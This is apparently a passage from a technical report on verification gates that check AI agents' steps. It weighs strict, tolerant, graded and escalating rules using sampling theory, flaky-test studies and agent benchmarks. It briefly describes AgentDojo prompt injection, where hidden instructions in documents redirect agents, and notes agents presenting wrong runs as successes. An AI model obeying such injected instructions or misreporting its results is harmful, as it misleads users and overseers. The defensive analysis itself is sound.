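A single unjustified condition is enough to do this. In one banking task, a program allowed only the tools on its list, which omitted a harmless query for a customer's past disputes. All nine valid test solutions used that query, so the program rejected them all. The model had tested its program before submitting it, but with a sample solution that did not use the query and never passed anyway. An agent facing a gate like this cannot get through by retrying, however good its work. Retrying would usually work if each check instead failed at random 2% of the time.

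Rules that a language model extracts from a written policy have the same weakness. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model translates a company policy into fixed rules once, and a program then tests every proposed tool call against all of them. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could have got past it. When the researchers switched off the program that screens for such faults, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work as written.

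Yu, Kim and Choi also found an easy way to catch bad rules that survive the screening. They replay recorded runs in which an agent without a gate succeeded, and count how often each rule would have blocked a call. One telecom rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests, because the model had turned a requirement that the bill be overdue into a prohibition. These counts roughly estimate the false-reject rate before anyone deploys the gate. The estimate is not exact because a successful run can still contain a forbidden call.

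The harm from a false reject depends on what the system does next. Li and colleagues compared their system with their own reproductions of other methods in 17 scripted scenarios on a simulated device, most of which included faults. Their reproduction of ToolGate, which checks conditions before and after each call, never accepted an unfinished task, but it stopped unnecessarily in 5 of the 14 scenarios in which completion was allowed. Li and colleagues' system finished all 14, partly because it can look for more evidence or retry when its rules permit. The two systems differ in several ways, so the comparison is better evidence about recovery than about strictness.

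### Experiments that change only the rule

To isolate the effect of strictness, an experiment must keep the checks and the work the same and change only how many checks have to pass. Few studies do this, and the two clearest examples do not involve tool-using agents.

*HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates programs that detect invented citations by looking them up in bibliographic databases. A strict rule that treated a citation as suspect if any one database lacked it flagged 72.9% of genuine citations. With the same lookups, a rule that flagged a citation only when the databases agreed that it was absent flagged 4.9% of genuine ones, but it also caught fewer fakes. The percentages depend on a simplified version of the lookup procedure, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the size of the gap. Databases often lack genuine publications, so each lookup produces many false rejects, and the strict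 rule accumulates them across databases.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found the opposite balance. A language model read each of 300 competition proofs several times. One rule rejected the proof if any reading found an error, and the other took a majority vote. With more readings, the strict rule became more accurate, while the majority vote barely improved. This is probably because a model misses most subtle errors on any one reading but rarely reports an error that isn't there, so repeated readings reduce α a good deal and β only a little.

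Their best method also divides the proof into ever smaller parts, so its results are not due to strictness alone. On 1,000 proofs, it raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, and lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%. Some of the proofs counted as sound may have been flawed, however. The researchers reviewed 20 rejected proofs that human graders had marked as correct, and in 10 of them the model had found a serious error that the graders missed. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were baseless. Whether the strict rule is worth the extra rejections therefore depends heavily on how often a check's objections are correct.

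### Experiments that put gates on agents

Experiments on tool-using agents mostly compare a gate with no gate. They can show whether a strict gate is useful, but not whether a more tolerant one would do better.

In one of the more careful studies, Reddy and colleagues tested an airline booking agent with four gates, any one of which could block a change to the database. The gates enforced the rules on cancellations, baggage charges and passenger numbers, and required the agent to read a record before changing it. GPT-4o-mini attempted 50 tasks five times each, with and without the gates. With the gates, average success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8% to 26%. A repetition with 15 new attempts per task found an average gain of 12.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 in the original.

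Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which at least one gate fired, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The stronger GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern, with success rising from 61.2% to 71.6% overall, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and the interval for the gain reaches almost to zero. In a retail setting, where the tools already block forbidden changes, the gates did not help.

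Reddy and colleagues also audited five candidate gates, counting a block as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution made the blocked call. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired. The baggage gate, one of the four in the main experiment, was wrong 40 of the 42 times it fired. In a separate test, the researchers removed one gate at a time from the full set of five. Removing the cancellation gate lowered average success by 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points.

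These removals come closest to testing strictness, because they change how many checks must pass while keeping the agent and the tasks the same. They suggest that a few accurate checks work better than a longer list, but the evidence is weak. The study reports no intervals for the changes, and the interval for its main result is 17 points wide. A suite of six gates also did better than the main suite of four, with 32% of tasks succeeding on all five attempts.

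Some of the improvement may come from the explanation the agent receives when a gate blocks it. Reddy and colleagues also did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked as well as the gates. It probably would not have helped in one task where the customer lies about the facts. Agents solved that task in 16 of 16 attempts with gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

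Yu, Kim and Choi ran a similar comparison on the airline tasks with a different agent model and their automatically compiled rules. Judged by a separate set of handwritten rules, 66.3% of the agent's changes to the database broke the policy without the gate, and 2.6% did with it. The agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, but the share of runs that completed the task without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. On retail tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of changes, and task success hardly changed.

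They then replaced the compiled gate with a language model that read the whole conversation before each change. Average success was 47.2% with the model and 47.6% with the gate. Checking with the language model took 347 model calls over 250 runs and lengthened the average run by 74%, whereas the gate needed no model calls and took microseconds per decision. The rate of success in all five attempts was 38% with the model and 32% with the gate. That difference isn't significant, but its interval runs from 6 points in favour of the gate to 18 points in favour of the model, so the study does not show that the two are equally good. The experiment varied the kind of checker but not the strictness, since either checker could block a call by itself.

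The same gate, however, lowered success on the attack-free tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the documents an agent reads. The drop ranged from 5 to 76 points, depending on the domain. The gate's rules stop the agent from using a recipient that the user did not name, which blocks attacks but also honest tasks such as paying the account number printed on a bill.

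A gate at the end of a task can only change which results the operator accepts. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) separates this effect from any change in the agent's behaviour. A verifier examined 229 finished retail runs and rejected 83 of the 137 wrong ones and 16 of the 92 correct ones, so it accepted 39% of wrong runs (α) and 83% of correct ones (β). Enforcing these verdicts reduced the share of runs that were wrong but presented as successes from 57.2% to 21.0%. That share was 58.3% in separate runs without a verifier, so nearly all of the benefit came from refusing results rather than from better work by the agent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate's strictness.

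The Afoud and Wu pilot is the weakest of these experiments as evidence about gates. It covers 47 runs of a small model on five questions. The versions without checks never answered and kept searching until they reached a step limit or the provider cut them off. A version with deterministic gates and no planning stage answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined in the other two. Its second round repeated the first exactly, so the ten runs amount to five. That version also had controls that are not checks, such as one that blocked repeated searches, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone might explain why the agent stopped looping.

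The pilot is more informative about where corrections came from. The gates rejected 24 answers, and in eight cases the agent then produced a different answer that passed. One more correction came from a language-model judge, which flagged an unfilled placeholder that the agent had submitted and all seven answer gates had passed. Afoud and Wu later wrote a fixed check for that error in three lines of code. Another judge rejected all five plans it reviewed, typically because the plan did not guarantee what a search would return. No plan could have met that condition, so the agent had to proceed without one.

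## Allowing some checks to fail

The strict gate in the running example holds back 146 correct steps out of every 1,000. One remedy is to let the agent advance when only one of the ten checks fails. This assumes that a single failure is more likely to be noise than a real defect, which depends on the kinds of defects that occur.

### The c-of-m rule

A tolerant gate runs m checks and advances if at most c of them fail. With c = 0 it is a strict gate. If every check fails with the same probability q, independently of the others, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, and the gate opens with probability

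P(open) = Σ C(m, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = c.

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the m checks fail. For a correct step in the running example, q is 2%, so with c = 1 the sum is 0.98¹⁰ + 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or 98.4%. For a spread defect, q is 50%, and the sum is 11/1,024, or 1.1%.

Local defects need a separate calculation, because the ten checks no longer behave alike. If the one useful check misses the defect (5% of the time), the gate opens as long as at most one of the other nine fails. If the useful check catches the defect (95%), it uses up the allowance, and the gate opens only if the other nine all pass. Together that gives

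0.05 × 0.987 + 0.95 × 0.834 = 84.1%.

| Failures allowed (c) | Correct steps accepted | Local defects accepted | Spread defects accepted | r, all defects local | r, all defects spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 84.1% | 1.1% | 82.4% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 5.5% | 80.2% | 98.7% |

Allowing one failure works very well if the defects are spread, because the gate accepts 133 more correct steps per 1,000 and only about two more wrong ones. If the defects are local, the gate accepts the same 133 additional correct steps but also 160 more wrong ones, and r falls to 82.4%, barely above the 80% the operator would have had with no gate.

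The tolerance changes the outcome only for steps that failed exactly one check. When defects are spread, 98.6% of these steps are correct, so the failure was almost always noise, but when defects are local, only 45% are correct.

Operators rarely know what share of wrong steps have local defects, so it helps to know how large that share can be before allowing one failed check does more harm than good. If a false accept is ten times as bad as a false reject, the share must be below about 7%. If the two errors are equally bad, the limit is 83%.

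### How many checks a defect trips

Local and spread defects are extremes. If two checks can each catch a defect 95% of the time, a gate that tolerates one failed check (c = 1) accepts 8.3% of such defects. With three such checks, it accepts 0.6%. The harm from tolerating one failure therefore depends on how many checks can catch the defect. It is severe with one check, acceptable with two, and almost zero with three or more.

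The evidence on real software faults is thin, but it suggests that many of them make very few tests fail. *FDG* (2021) used 349 faults from a collection of real Java bugs, and each made 2.3 tests fail on average. *Understanding Bug-Reproducing Tests* (2026) found that 80% of bug-reproducing tests covered a bug that no other such test covered. That is a share of tests rather than of bugs, and it leaves out any ordinary tests that the same bugs might have made fail. Such small numbers of failures are a particular problem for a tolerance set as a percentage of tests. In a suite of 1,000 tests, a 1% tolerance allows ten failures, about four times as many as the average fault in *FDG* causes.

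Security patches give a cleaner example of local defects. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a language model write 319 patches for 64 known vulnerabilities in Java programs, then checked whether each patch compiled, passed the project's ordinary tests and blocked a known exploit. Only 79 patches passed all three checks. Another 33 compiled and passed every ordinary test but remained exploitable, and one stopped the exploit but broke an ordinary test. A gate that allowed one failure out of three would accept all 113, and only 70% of those would be correct. Among patches for permission flaws, 35% were functional but insecure. Only the exploit check catches such patches, so a gate that tolerates any single failure would let them through.

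### Acceptance sampling

Factories have used the c-of-m rule since the 1920s, calling it acceptance sampling. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) describes how to judge a lot, or batch of similar parts, without inspecting every piece. The inspector draws n pieces at random and accepts the lot if at most c of them, the acceptance number, are defective. Otherwise, someone inspects all the remaining pieces and replaces the bad ones.

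Two risks describe such a plan. The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a lot that is just bad enough to be unacceptable, and the producer's risk is the probability that a lot of normal quality fails. They correspond to α and 1 − β for a gate. A fuller description is the operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of acceptance against the share of defective pieces in the lot. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards agency, works one out for samples of 52 pieces with three defects allowed. The plan accepts 99.8% of lots in which 1% of the pieces are defective, 73.9% at 5% defective, and 11.5% at 12%. A designer fixes two points on the curve, one for each risk, and solves for n and c. (NIST writes α for the producer's risk and β for the consumer's, so its letters need converting.)

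*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) shows what a tolerance is for. Each plan below is for lots of 1,000 pieces and has a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 3% defective pieces. In normal production, 0.45% of pieces are defective.

| Defects allowed (c) | Pieces sampled (n) | Normal lots that fail | Average pieces inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 28.7% | 340 |
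| 1 | 125 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 2 | 170 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 3 | 210 | 1.6% | 223 |

The consumer is equally well protected in every row, because the sample grows with the tolerance. The plan with no tolerance has the smallest sample but requires the most inspection overall, because many good lots fail and then need a full inspection.

An operator who relaxes a gate from "ten out of ten" to "nine out of ten" keeps the same number of checks, whereas the factory's method would add more. Adding checks works for spread defects. With 14 checks and one failure allowed, the gate in the running example accepts 96.9% of correct steps and still only 0.1% of wrong ones. Adding checks achieves almost nothing for local defects. If none of the four new checks can detect the defect, the gate still accepts 78% of the wrong steps.

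The analogy with sampling fails here because checks on a step are not interchangeable. Dodge and Romig assume that pieces come from a common source and are drawn at random, so every piece is equally informative and a larger sample always gives more information about the lot. But "the tests pass" and "the file has a licence header" concern different properties, and a hundred checks like the second give no information about whether the tests pass.

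Factory sampling and gates also differ in where their errors come from. Dodge and Romig assume that inspection never misses a defect, so all the uncertainty comes from the pieces that weren't inspected. A factory's tolerance allows for real defects, because a good lot may contain a few. A gate usually runs every check it has, and its tolerance is meant to allow for checks that fail by mistake. But when a failed check is correct, the tolerance lets through a real violation of something the operator asked for. Even for factories, Dodge and Romig warned that sampling might be unsuitable for vitally important characteristics when it is feasible to inspect every piece.

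### Why some buyers allow no defects

In 1986 the US Department of Defense ordered its specifications changed so that a lot could pass outright only if the sample contained no defects. Liuzza and Pap explain why in *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans*. The department's contracts required fully conforming goods, but the sampling plans then in use accepted samples with defects as proof of conformity. Both parties had come to think of a lot with two defects as having simply passed. The department wanted every defect to lead to some action, and it worried that a small fault in a $5 part could disable a $5 million system. An industry standard, SAE's *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*, likewise calls plans that allow defects "no longer desirable".

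The statistical case for these plans is weak, as SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* explains. For the same standard of bad lot, a zero-acceptance plan protects the consumer no better than a plan that allows some defects in the sample. It needs a smaller sample, but it fails more good lots. It also encourages people to think that a clean sample means a perfect lot. Liuzza and Pap concede most of this, but they argue that the plans are meant to change how suppliers behave. They add that when a sample contains a defect, the buyer only withholds acceptance while the two sides investigate, and may still accept the lot.

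Their argument seems stronger for agents than for factories. A batch with one bad screw in a hundred may still be usable, whereas a true failure on a step means that a named requirement is unmet. The softer consequence also applies to agents, since a gate that holds a step for a second look does much less harm than one that discards the work.

### What remains of the guarantee

If no check ever passes a false property, tolerating up to c failed checks weakens the strict gate's guarantee from "every checked property holds" to "at most c of the m checked properties are false", because at least m − c checks must pass.

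Pitsane and Mogale state the same result for a share of the checks. If their threshold is 1 − ε, at most a share ε can fail on any step that advances. Because failures come in whole numbers, a small set of checks may allow none. With ε = 10%, a gate with ten checks allows one failure, but deleting one check makes the gate strict, because one failure in nine is more than 10%.

The weaker guarantee does not say which properties are false. With ten checks and c = 1, the missing property could be a comment in the right format or the customer's consent to a payment. The log of a particular run does record which check failed, but the rule ignores that information, and so does a later step that starts work on the assumption that everything holds. (Tolerated failures can also pile up over a chain of steps.)

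If the checks can pass false properties, an open gate no longer guarantees even that at most c properties are false, and only the odds formula still applies. For local defects in the running example, the likelihood ratio of an open gate is 98.4/84.1, or about 1.17, when some checks may fail, compared with 19.6 for the strict gate.

### Repeating a flaky check

A blanket tolerance allows for any failure, whether or not it reflects a real problem. The operator usually wants to allow only false failures, and one way to identify them is to run the failed check again.

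Suppose the checks in the running example make independent errors on each run. The operator could rerun each failed check once and count it as failed only if it fails twice. A correct step then fails a given check with probability 0.02², or 0.04%, and the gate accepts 99.6% of correct steps. This takes an average of 0.2 extra runs per correct step. However, a wrong step also gets a second chance to pass every check that caught it. A fairer procedure runs every check three times and takes the majority result, whether or not the first run failed.

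| Rule | Correct steps accepted | Local defects accepted | Spread defects accepted | r, all defects local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass, one run each | 81.7% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 98.7% |
| One check may fail | 98.4% | 84.1% | 1.1% | 82.4% |
| Failed checks get one rerun | 99.6% | 9.7% | 5.6% | 97.6% |
| Majority of three runs per check | 98.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The majority rule matches the tolerance on correct steps and beats even the strict gate on local defects. It takes about twice as many runs, because a third run is needed only when the first two disagree. In Dodge and Romig's double sampling of lots, the inspector similarly takes a second sample only if the first falls between a clear pass and a clear failure.

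These figures are a best case, because a check that rejects good work for a fixed reason will reject it on every run. The share of failures that are noise also varies widely. *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (2025) found that a quarter of job failures across 80 projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, were flaky when rerun. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) reports that at Google, flakiness accounted for 84% of the cases in which a previously passing test failed after a code change.

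*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) examines reruns in 1,960 open-source Java projects, where a build is one automatic run of a project's checks. Developers reran 52,610 builds, and 35,634 of them (67.7%) were flaky, meaning that their outcome changed at some point with no change to the code. Of the flaky builds, 10,406 needed at least two reruns before the outcome changed, and a few needed as many as 20. On average, builds with reruns took 19 hours from first start to final result and used 5 hours of computing time, compared with 0.3 hours on both measures for the rest. Much of the 19 hours is probably time before a developer started the rerun, which an automatic gate would save, but the computing time is harder to avoid.

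Repeating a check is also a poor way to find rare flakiness in advance. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that if a check wrongly fails once in a thousand runs, 1,000 runs have only a 63% chance of revealing it. The study recommends a few reruns for routine changes and more before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness.

The worst mistake is to assume that a flaky check can't reveal real faults. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) examined the tests of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and found that 38.3% of them were flaky in some builds and revealed real faults in others. Existing tools for spotting flaky tests labelled 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky. Chromium's developers are expected to investigate a failure only if it recurs in all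 five reruns. This filters out many false alarms, but if a real fault makes a test fail half the time, the test would fail all five reruns only about 3% of the time.

### Repairing the check

Repairing unreliable checks removes their false rejects without allowing any check to fail, and one repair may fix many checks. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects, which contained 810 flaky tests. Three quarters of the flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail in the same runs, and the average cluster contained 13.5 tests. The main causes were unreliable networks and unstable outside services.

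Allowing some checks to fail works best when false failures happen one at a time. If a network fault makes 13 checks fail together, allowing one failure doesn't help, and allowing 13 would let through nearly any defect. Clustered failures can be easier to repair, though, because restoring the connection or replacing the outside service with a local copy may fix all of them.

Parry and colleagues cite an industrial case study in which developers spent up to 1.28% of their time repairing flaky tests, at about $2,250 a month. *Cross-Project Flakiness* cites a figure of at least 2.5% of productive time for dealing with flaky tests in general, and describes the cost of rerunning them as negligible by comparison. Rerunning is therefore cheaper for an occasional failure, but repair makes more sense for a check that every step has to pass.

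### Mandatory and advisory checks

The remaining option is to decide beforehand which failures matter. Mandatory checks must all pass, while a failed advisory check leads to a warning or counts against a limited allowance. Pitsane and Mogale end up here after trying several thresholds: they would let advisory checks fail but hold every mandatory one to the strict setting. (Giving each check its own weight takes the same idea further.)

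In the running example, suppose one check is mandatory and at most one of the other nine may fail. The gate then accepts 96.7% of correct steps. If the mandatory check is the one that can detect local defects, the gate accepts 4.9% of them, and r is 98.7%, the same as for the strict gate. If only an advisory check can detect them, the gate accepts 84.1%, the same as under the blanket tolerance. The benefit of making one check mandatory therefore depends on how well the operator guesses where the serious defects will be.

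Operators can sort checks by how much the checked property matters or by how much they trust the check, and these criteria conflict when an important property has only an unreliable check. *FinVerify* (2026), a system for verifying the claims of financial agents, sorts by trust. It accepts a claim only if every required check passes, but only a deterministic check can establish a violation. When a heuristic check fails, such as one that uses a trained model to judge whether a text supports a claim, the system abstains instead of rejecting the claim. This avoids treating the failure as proof of a violation, but it doesn't let more good work through, because the claim still isn't accepted.

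*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a voice assistant for cars in which a program checks the agent's drafts and raises either "hard" or advisory findings. Hard findings come from fixed checks whose results are certain, for example that the agent used a destination code that no earlier tool result contained. These always send the draft back for revision. Advisory findings reach the agent only if a language model confirms them. That model can discard an advisory finding but can't add one or overrule a hard one, so at worst its mistakes cause a warning to be missed. Hard findings can't hold the agent back indefinitely, because the published algorithm limits the number of revisions and sends the last one without checking it again.

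On 30 hidden test tasks with three attempts each, the system succeeded in 66.7% of attempts, compared with 60.0% for the organisers' baseline. It succeeded in all three attempts on 16 tasks, compared with 15 for the baseline. Each attempt used 362,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), up from 82,000, and each turn took 19.2 seconds, up from 3.2, which is a long wait for a driver. Bouchekir and colleagues did not test the system without the split between hard and advisory findings, so neither the small gain nor the large increase in tokens and time can be attributed to the split alone.

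## Weighing checks by how reliable they are

Sorting checks into mandatory and advisory ones gives an operator two weights. A graded rule gives each check result its own weight, based on how often that check is wrong. No rule does better if the weights are accurate, but accurate weights are hard to determine.

### Adding up the evidence

A pass multiplies the odds that a step is correct by β/α. A failure multiplies them by (1 − β)/(1 − α), the probability that a correct step fails the check divided by the probability that a wrong one does. If the checks err independently, all these factors multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

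log-odds after = log-odds before + the weights of all the results,

where a pass has the weight log(β/α) and a failure has the weight log((1 − β)/(1 − α)). A total of ℓ corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)).

In the running example with spread defects, the odds start at 4 to 1, so the log-odds start at 1.39 (natural logarithm). Each pass adds 0.67 and each failure subtracts 3.22, so it takes almost five passes to make up for one failure. A step that passes all ten checks ends with log-odds of 8.12, a probability of 99.97%. A step that fails one check and passes the other nine ends at 4.22, or 98.6%.

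Several checks described earlier have published error rates, from which we can work out their weights.

| Check | A pass multiplies the odds by | Weight | A failure multiplies the odds by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althoubi's full command checker | 21 | +3.1 | 0.10 | −2.3 |
| Althoubi's reduced checker | 2 | +0.7 | at most 0.003 | −5.8 or lower |
| Wang and Qi's airline judge | 7.9 | +2.1 | 0.23 | −1.5 |
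| Agents' checks of their own work (Luo and colleagues) | 2.3 | +0.9 | 0.16 | −1.8 |

A single reliability figure for each check would hide the difference between the weight of a pass and the weight of a failure. A pass from the reduced checker means little, but a failure is close to conclusive, because the checker rejected none of 1,986 valid commands. (The 0.003 uses the 95% upper bound on its false-reject rate.) A check that accepts wrong steps more often than correct ones is also useful because, as Aksu points out, swapping its verdicts turns it into an informative check.

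An operator can also add logarithms to work out how many checks a step needs. In Aksu's example, where 55% of steps are correct and each pass multiplies the odds by four, a step must pass four independent checks to reach a 99% probability of being correct and seven to reach 99.99%.

*Split the Labor* (2026) uses the same sum to combine sources that each list possible answers. An answer's absence from a list counts as evidence against that answer. Because the result is a probability, one threshold works for cases with different numbers of sources. For the same reason, an operator can add or remove a gate's checks without choosing a new tolerance. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) applies the sum to an agent's whole run. Each action and observation adds its own weight to the log-odds that the final answer is correct.

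### The threshold follows from the costs

Let q be the probability that a step is correct, L_a the cost of a false accept and L_r the cost of a false reject. Advancing has an expected cost of (1 − q)L_a, and holding has an expected cost of qL_r. Advancing is the cheaper choice when

q ≥ L_a / (L_a + L_r),

or, in terms of odds, when the odds that the step is correct are at least L_a/L_r. If a false accept costs ten times as much as a false reject, the gate should advance at odds of 10 to 1 or better, which is a probability of 90.9%.

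Two classical results support this rule. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that accepting the steps with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest β of any rule that keeps α below a given limit. C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for pattern recognition is to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss, or to decline to decide when declining has a lower expected loss. Both results assume that the operator knows the true probabilities.

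### Where the strict and tolerant gates fit in

If a check never fails correct work, 1 − β is zero, and a failure multiplies the odds by zero. Passing other checks can't raise the odds again, so a single failure on that check blocks the action. If every check is like this and passing all of them meets the threshold, the graded rule is the same as the strict gate.

A tolerant gate counts passes, which is right when all the checks have the same two weights, as they do for spread defects, but wrong when the weights differ. If an operator knows which check can detect a local defect, the graded rule uses only that check and gives the other nine a weight of zero, which avoids most of the strict gate's false rejects.

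The operator usually doesn't know where a defect will be, so suppose a local defect is equally likely to be at any of the ten checks. The table gives the probability that a step is correct after each number of failures.

| Failed checks | All defects local | Half local, half spread | All defects spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.97% |
| One | 45.5% | 62.2% | 98.6% |
| Two | 29.5% | 39.2% | 58.2% |

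When defects are local, a gate that tolerates one failed check combines two very different groups of steps. Of every 1,000 steps, 662 fail no check and 293 fail one, and the gate's overall r of 82.4% describes neither group.

For local defects, the table applies Bayes' rule to each possible position of the defect and combines the answers. Adding up ten separate weights would give the wrong figures, because a defect that sits at one check does not sit at the others, so the results are not independent among wrong steps. Each check passes 88.7% of wrong steps, averaged over the possible positions, and adding the weights would give a 91.6% probability that a step is right after a clean pass and 63.5% after a single failure.

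The simple gate that matches the graded rule depends on L_a/L_r, the ratio of the loss from a false accept to the loss from a false reject. The table shows the ranges of this ratio.

| Best rule | All defects local | All defects spread |
|---|---|---|
| Hold every step | Above 78 | Above about 3,350 |
| Every check must pass | 0.83 to 78 | 68 to about 3,350 |
| One check may fail | 0.42 to 0.83 | 1.4 to 68 |

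For local defects, a gate that tolerates one failure is better than the strict gate only if a false reject is worse than a false accept, which is rare in agent work. For spread defects, even an operator who considers a false accept ten times as bad as a false reject should tolerate one failure. Two operators who use the same checks and weigh the two errors the same way can therefore both be right to use different gates, if their agents make different kinds of mistakes.

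### When a requirement should not be traded

Some checks should be able to veto an action even though they make mistakes, because they test a requirement that nothing else can make up for. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) considers gates for permission, budget and evidence. If an agent doesn't have permission to make a payment, having plenty of money in the budget doesn't give it permission.

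Besanson works out when a weighted sum respects such vetoes. Each gate adds its weight to the sum if satisfied and nothing if it objects. The sum can let a vetoed action through if and only if the gates can reach the threshold with one of them objecting. With three gates worth one point each, a threshold of 2.5 preserves every veto, but a threshold of 2 lets any two gates override the third. Besanson also tested 264 combinations of weights and thresholds, and the worst admitted 48 of the 98 patterns of verdicts that a strict rule would hold back.

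This doesn't conflict with the likelihood rule, which combines evidence about a single question, whether the step is correct. When several requirements must all hold, the operator can weigh the evidence for each one separately and require each to reach its own threshold. For example, the operator may reasonably accept the result of three noisy tests of whether a customer consented over a fourth that disagrees, but should not let a correct price make up for missing consent.

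### Smoothing the decision

The logistic curve turned log-odds into a probability above. Some designs also use it to make the decision itself gradual, so the gate advances with a probability that rises smoothly with the score instead of switching from hold to advance at a threshold. The two uses are separate, so a gate can weigh evidence in fine detail and still decide with a hard threshold.

Suppose a gate advances a step with probability 1/(1 + e^(−20(s − 0.9))), where s is the share of checks passed, 20 is the steepness and 0.9 is the midpoint. A step that passes every check advances 88% of the time, so the gate holds it 12% of the time for no reason. A step that fails one check in ten advances half the time.

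In the running example, this gate accepts 80.5% of correct steps and 45% of local defects, which gives an r of 87.6%. The strict gate accepts more correct steps (81.7%) and far fewer local defects (4.2%). Making the curve steeper helps only partly. At a steepness of 46, a step with no failures advances 99% of the time, but a step with one failure still advances half the time because it falls exactly at the curve's midpoint.

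Randomizing cannot reduce the expected loss. If a gate sometimes advances and sometimes holds the same kind of step, its expected loss is a weighted average of the losses from advancing and from holding, which is never lower than the smaller of the two. Pitsane and Mogale chose a hard cutoff because soft confidence scores compound when an agent runs in a loop.

Smoothing a gate's threshold is useful during tuning. Gradient descent, the standard way to train machine-learning models, improves a rule by making small changes in the direction that reduces error. With a hard threshold, a small change usually leaves every decision the same, so the error doesn't change and gradient descent has no direction to move in. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for combining verifiers, mentions replacing a hard threshold with a logistic curve for this reason. An operator can train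 the gate with the smooth curve and then deploy it with the hard threshold.

It can also help when tiny differences in the input would flip the decision. *CAGE* (2026), a method for authorising an agent's tool calls when the data the tools return may be slightly off, smooths the score rather than the decision, subtracts a safety margin, and then applies a fixed threshold. If the underlying gate never overestimates how far an action lies inside the permitted region, only actions that clear the boundary by more than the margin get through. The margin also blocks some permitted actions near the boundary.

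### A middle band that escalates

The gate can handle borderline steps better if it has a third option, which is to escalate, for example by asking a person or running a more intensive check. Suppose escalating incurs a loss of L_e and always settles the question. Expected loss is then lowest if the gate advances when q is at least 1 − L_e/L_a, holds when q is at most L_e/L_r, and escalates in between.

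With penalties of 10 for a false accept, 1 for a false reject and 0.4 for an escalation, the gate advances at 96% confidence or above and holds at 40% or below. In the running example with local defects, a clean step advances, a step with one failure goes to review and a step with two or more failures is held. The total penalty per 1,000 steps is about 214, compared with 230 for the strict gate and 1,700 for a tolerance of one. The improvement over the strict gate is modest because 293 steps need review. If the penalty for an escalation were above 0.91, the review band would disappear and the gate should decide every step without review.

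In *SFGA*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested such a band on decisions about whether to buy a dataset for training a model. Their gate estimates three qualities of the data, each with a confidence interval. If the intervals are narrow, the samples are large enough, and the results are clear and in agreement, the gate decides from the statistics alone. Otherwise, one language model argues for the purchase, another argues against it, and a third decides.

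| Policy | Correct decisions | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 75% | $0.004 |
| Escalate at random, same budget as the gate | 82% | $0.017 |
| Always escalate | 83% | $0.020 |
| Escalate uncertain cases | 90% | $0.017 |

The test is small and artificial, with 12 constructed datasets run five times each. The gate also escalated 50 of the 60 cases, so its advantage over always escalating comes from four decisions. The more useful finding is that the reviewers were unreliable. Swapping the order of the two sides' arguments reversed the verdict in 52% of cases, and the side arguing against the purchase won 80% of the debates. The calculation above was for a reviewer who is always right, and a reviewer this erratic is worth much less.

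Escalation also does nothing for wrong steps that score above the band. In *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model screens the work of a team of agents and either passes it or sends it to a language-model reviewer, which can accept it or explain what to fix. The screen caught 91.3% to 95.3% of planted errors, and the system used 14.6% to 21.7% fewer tokens than having the language model judge everything. But the remaining 4.7% to 8.7% of planted errors passed without review.

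### Are the probabilities right?

The main objection to graded rules is that they need figures operators rarely have. If an operator assumes that defects are spread when they are local, and the cost ratio is ten to one, the gate advances steps that fail exactly one check, even though more than half of those steps are wrong.

A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the steps scored at 90% are correct. Researchers often measure the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with zero being a perfect result.

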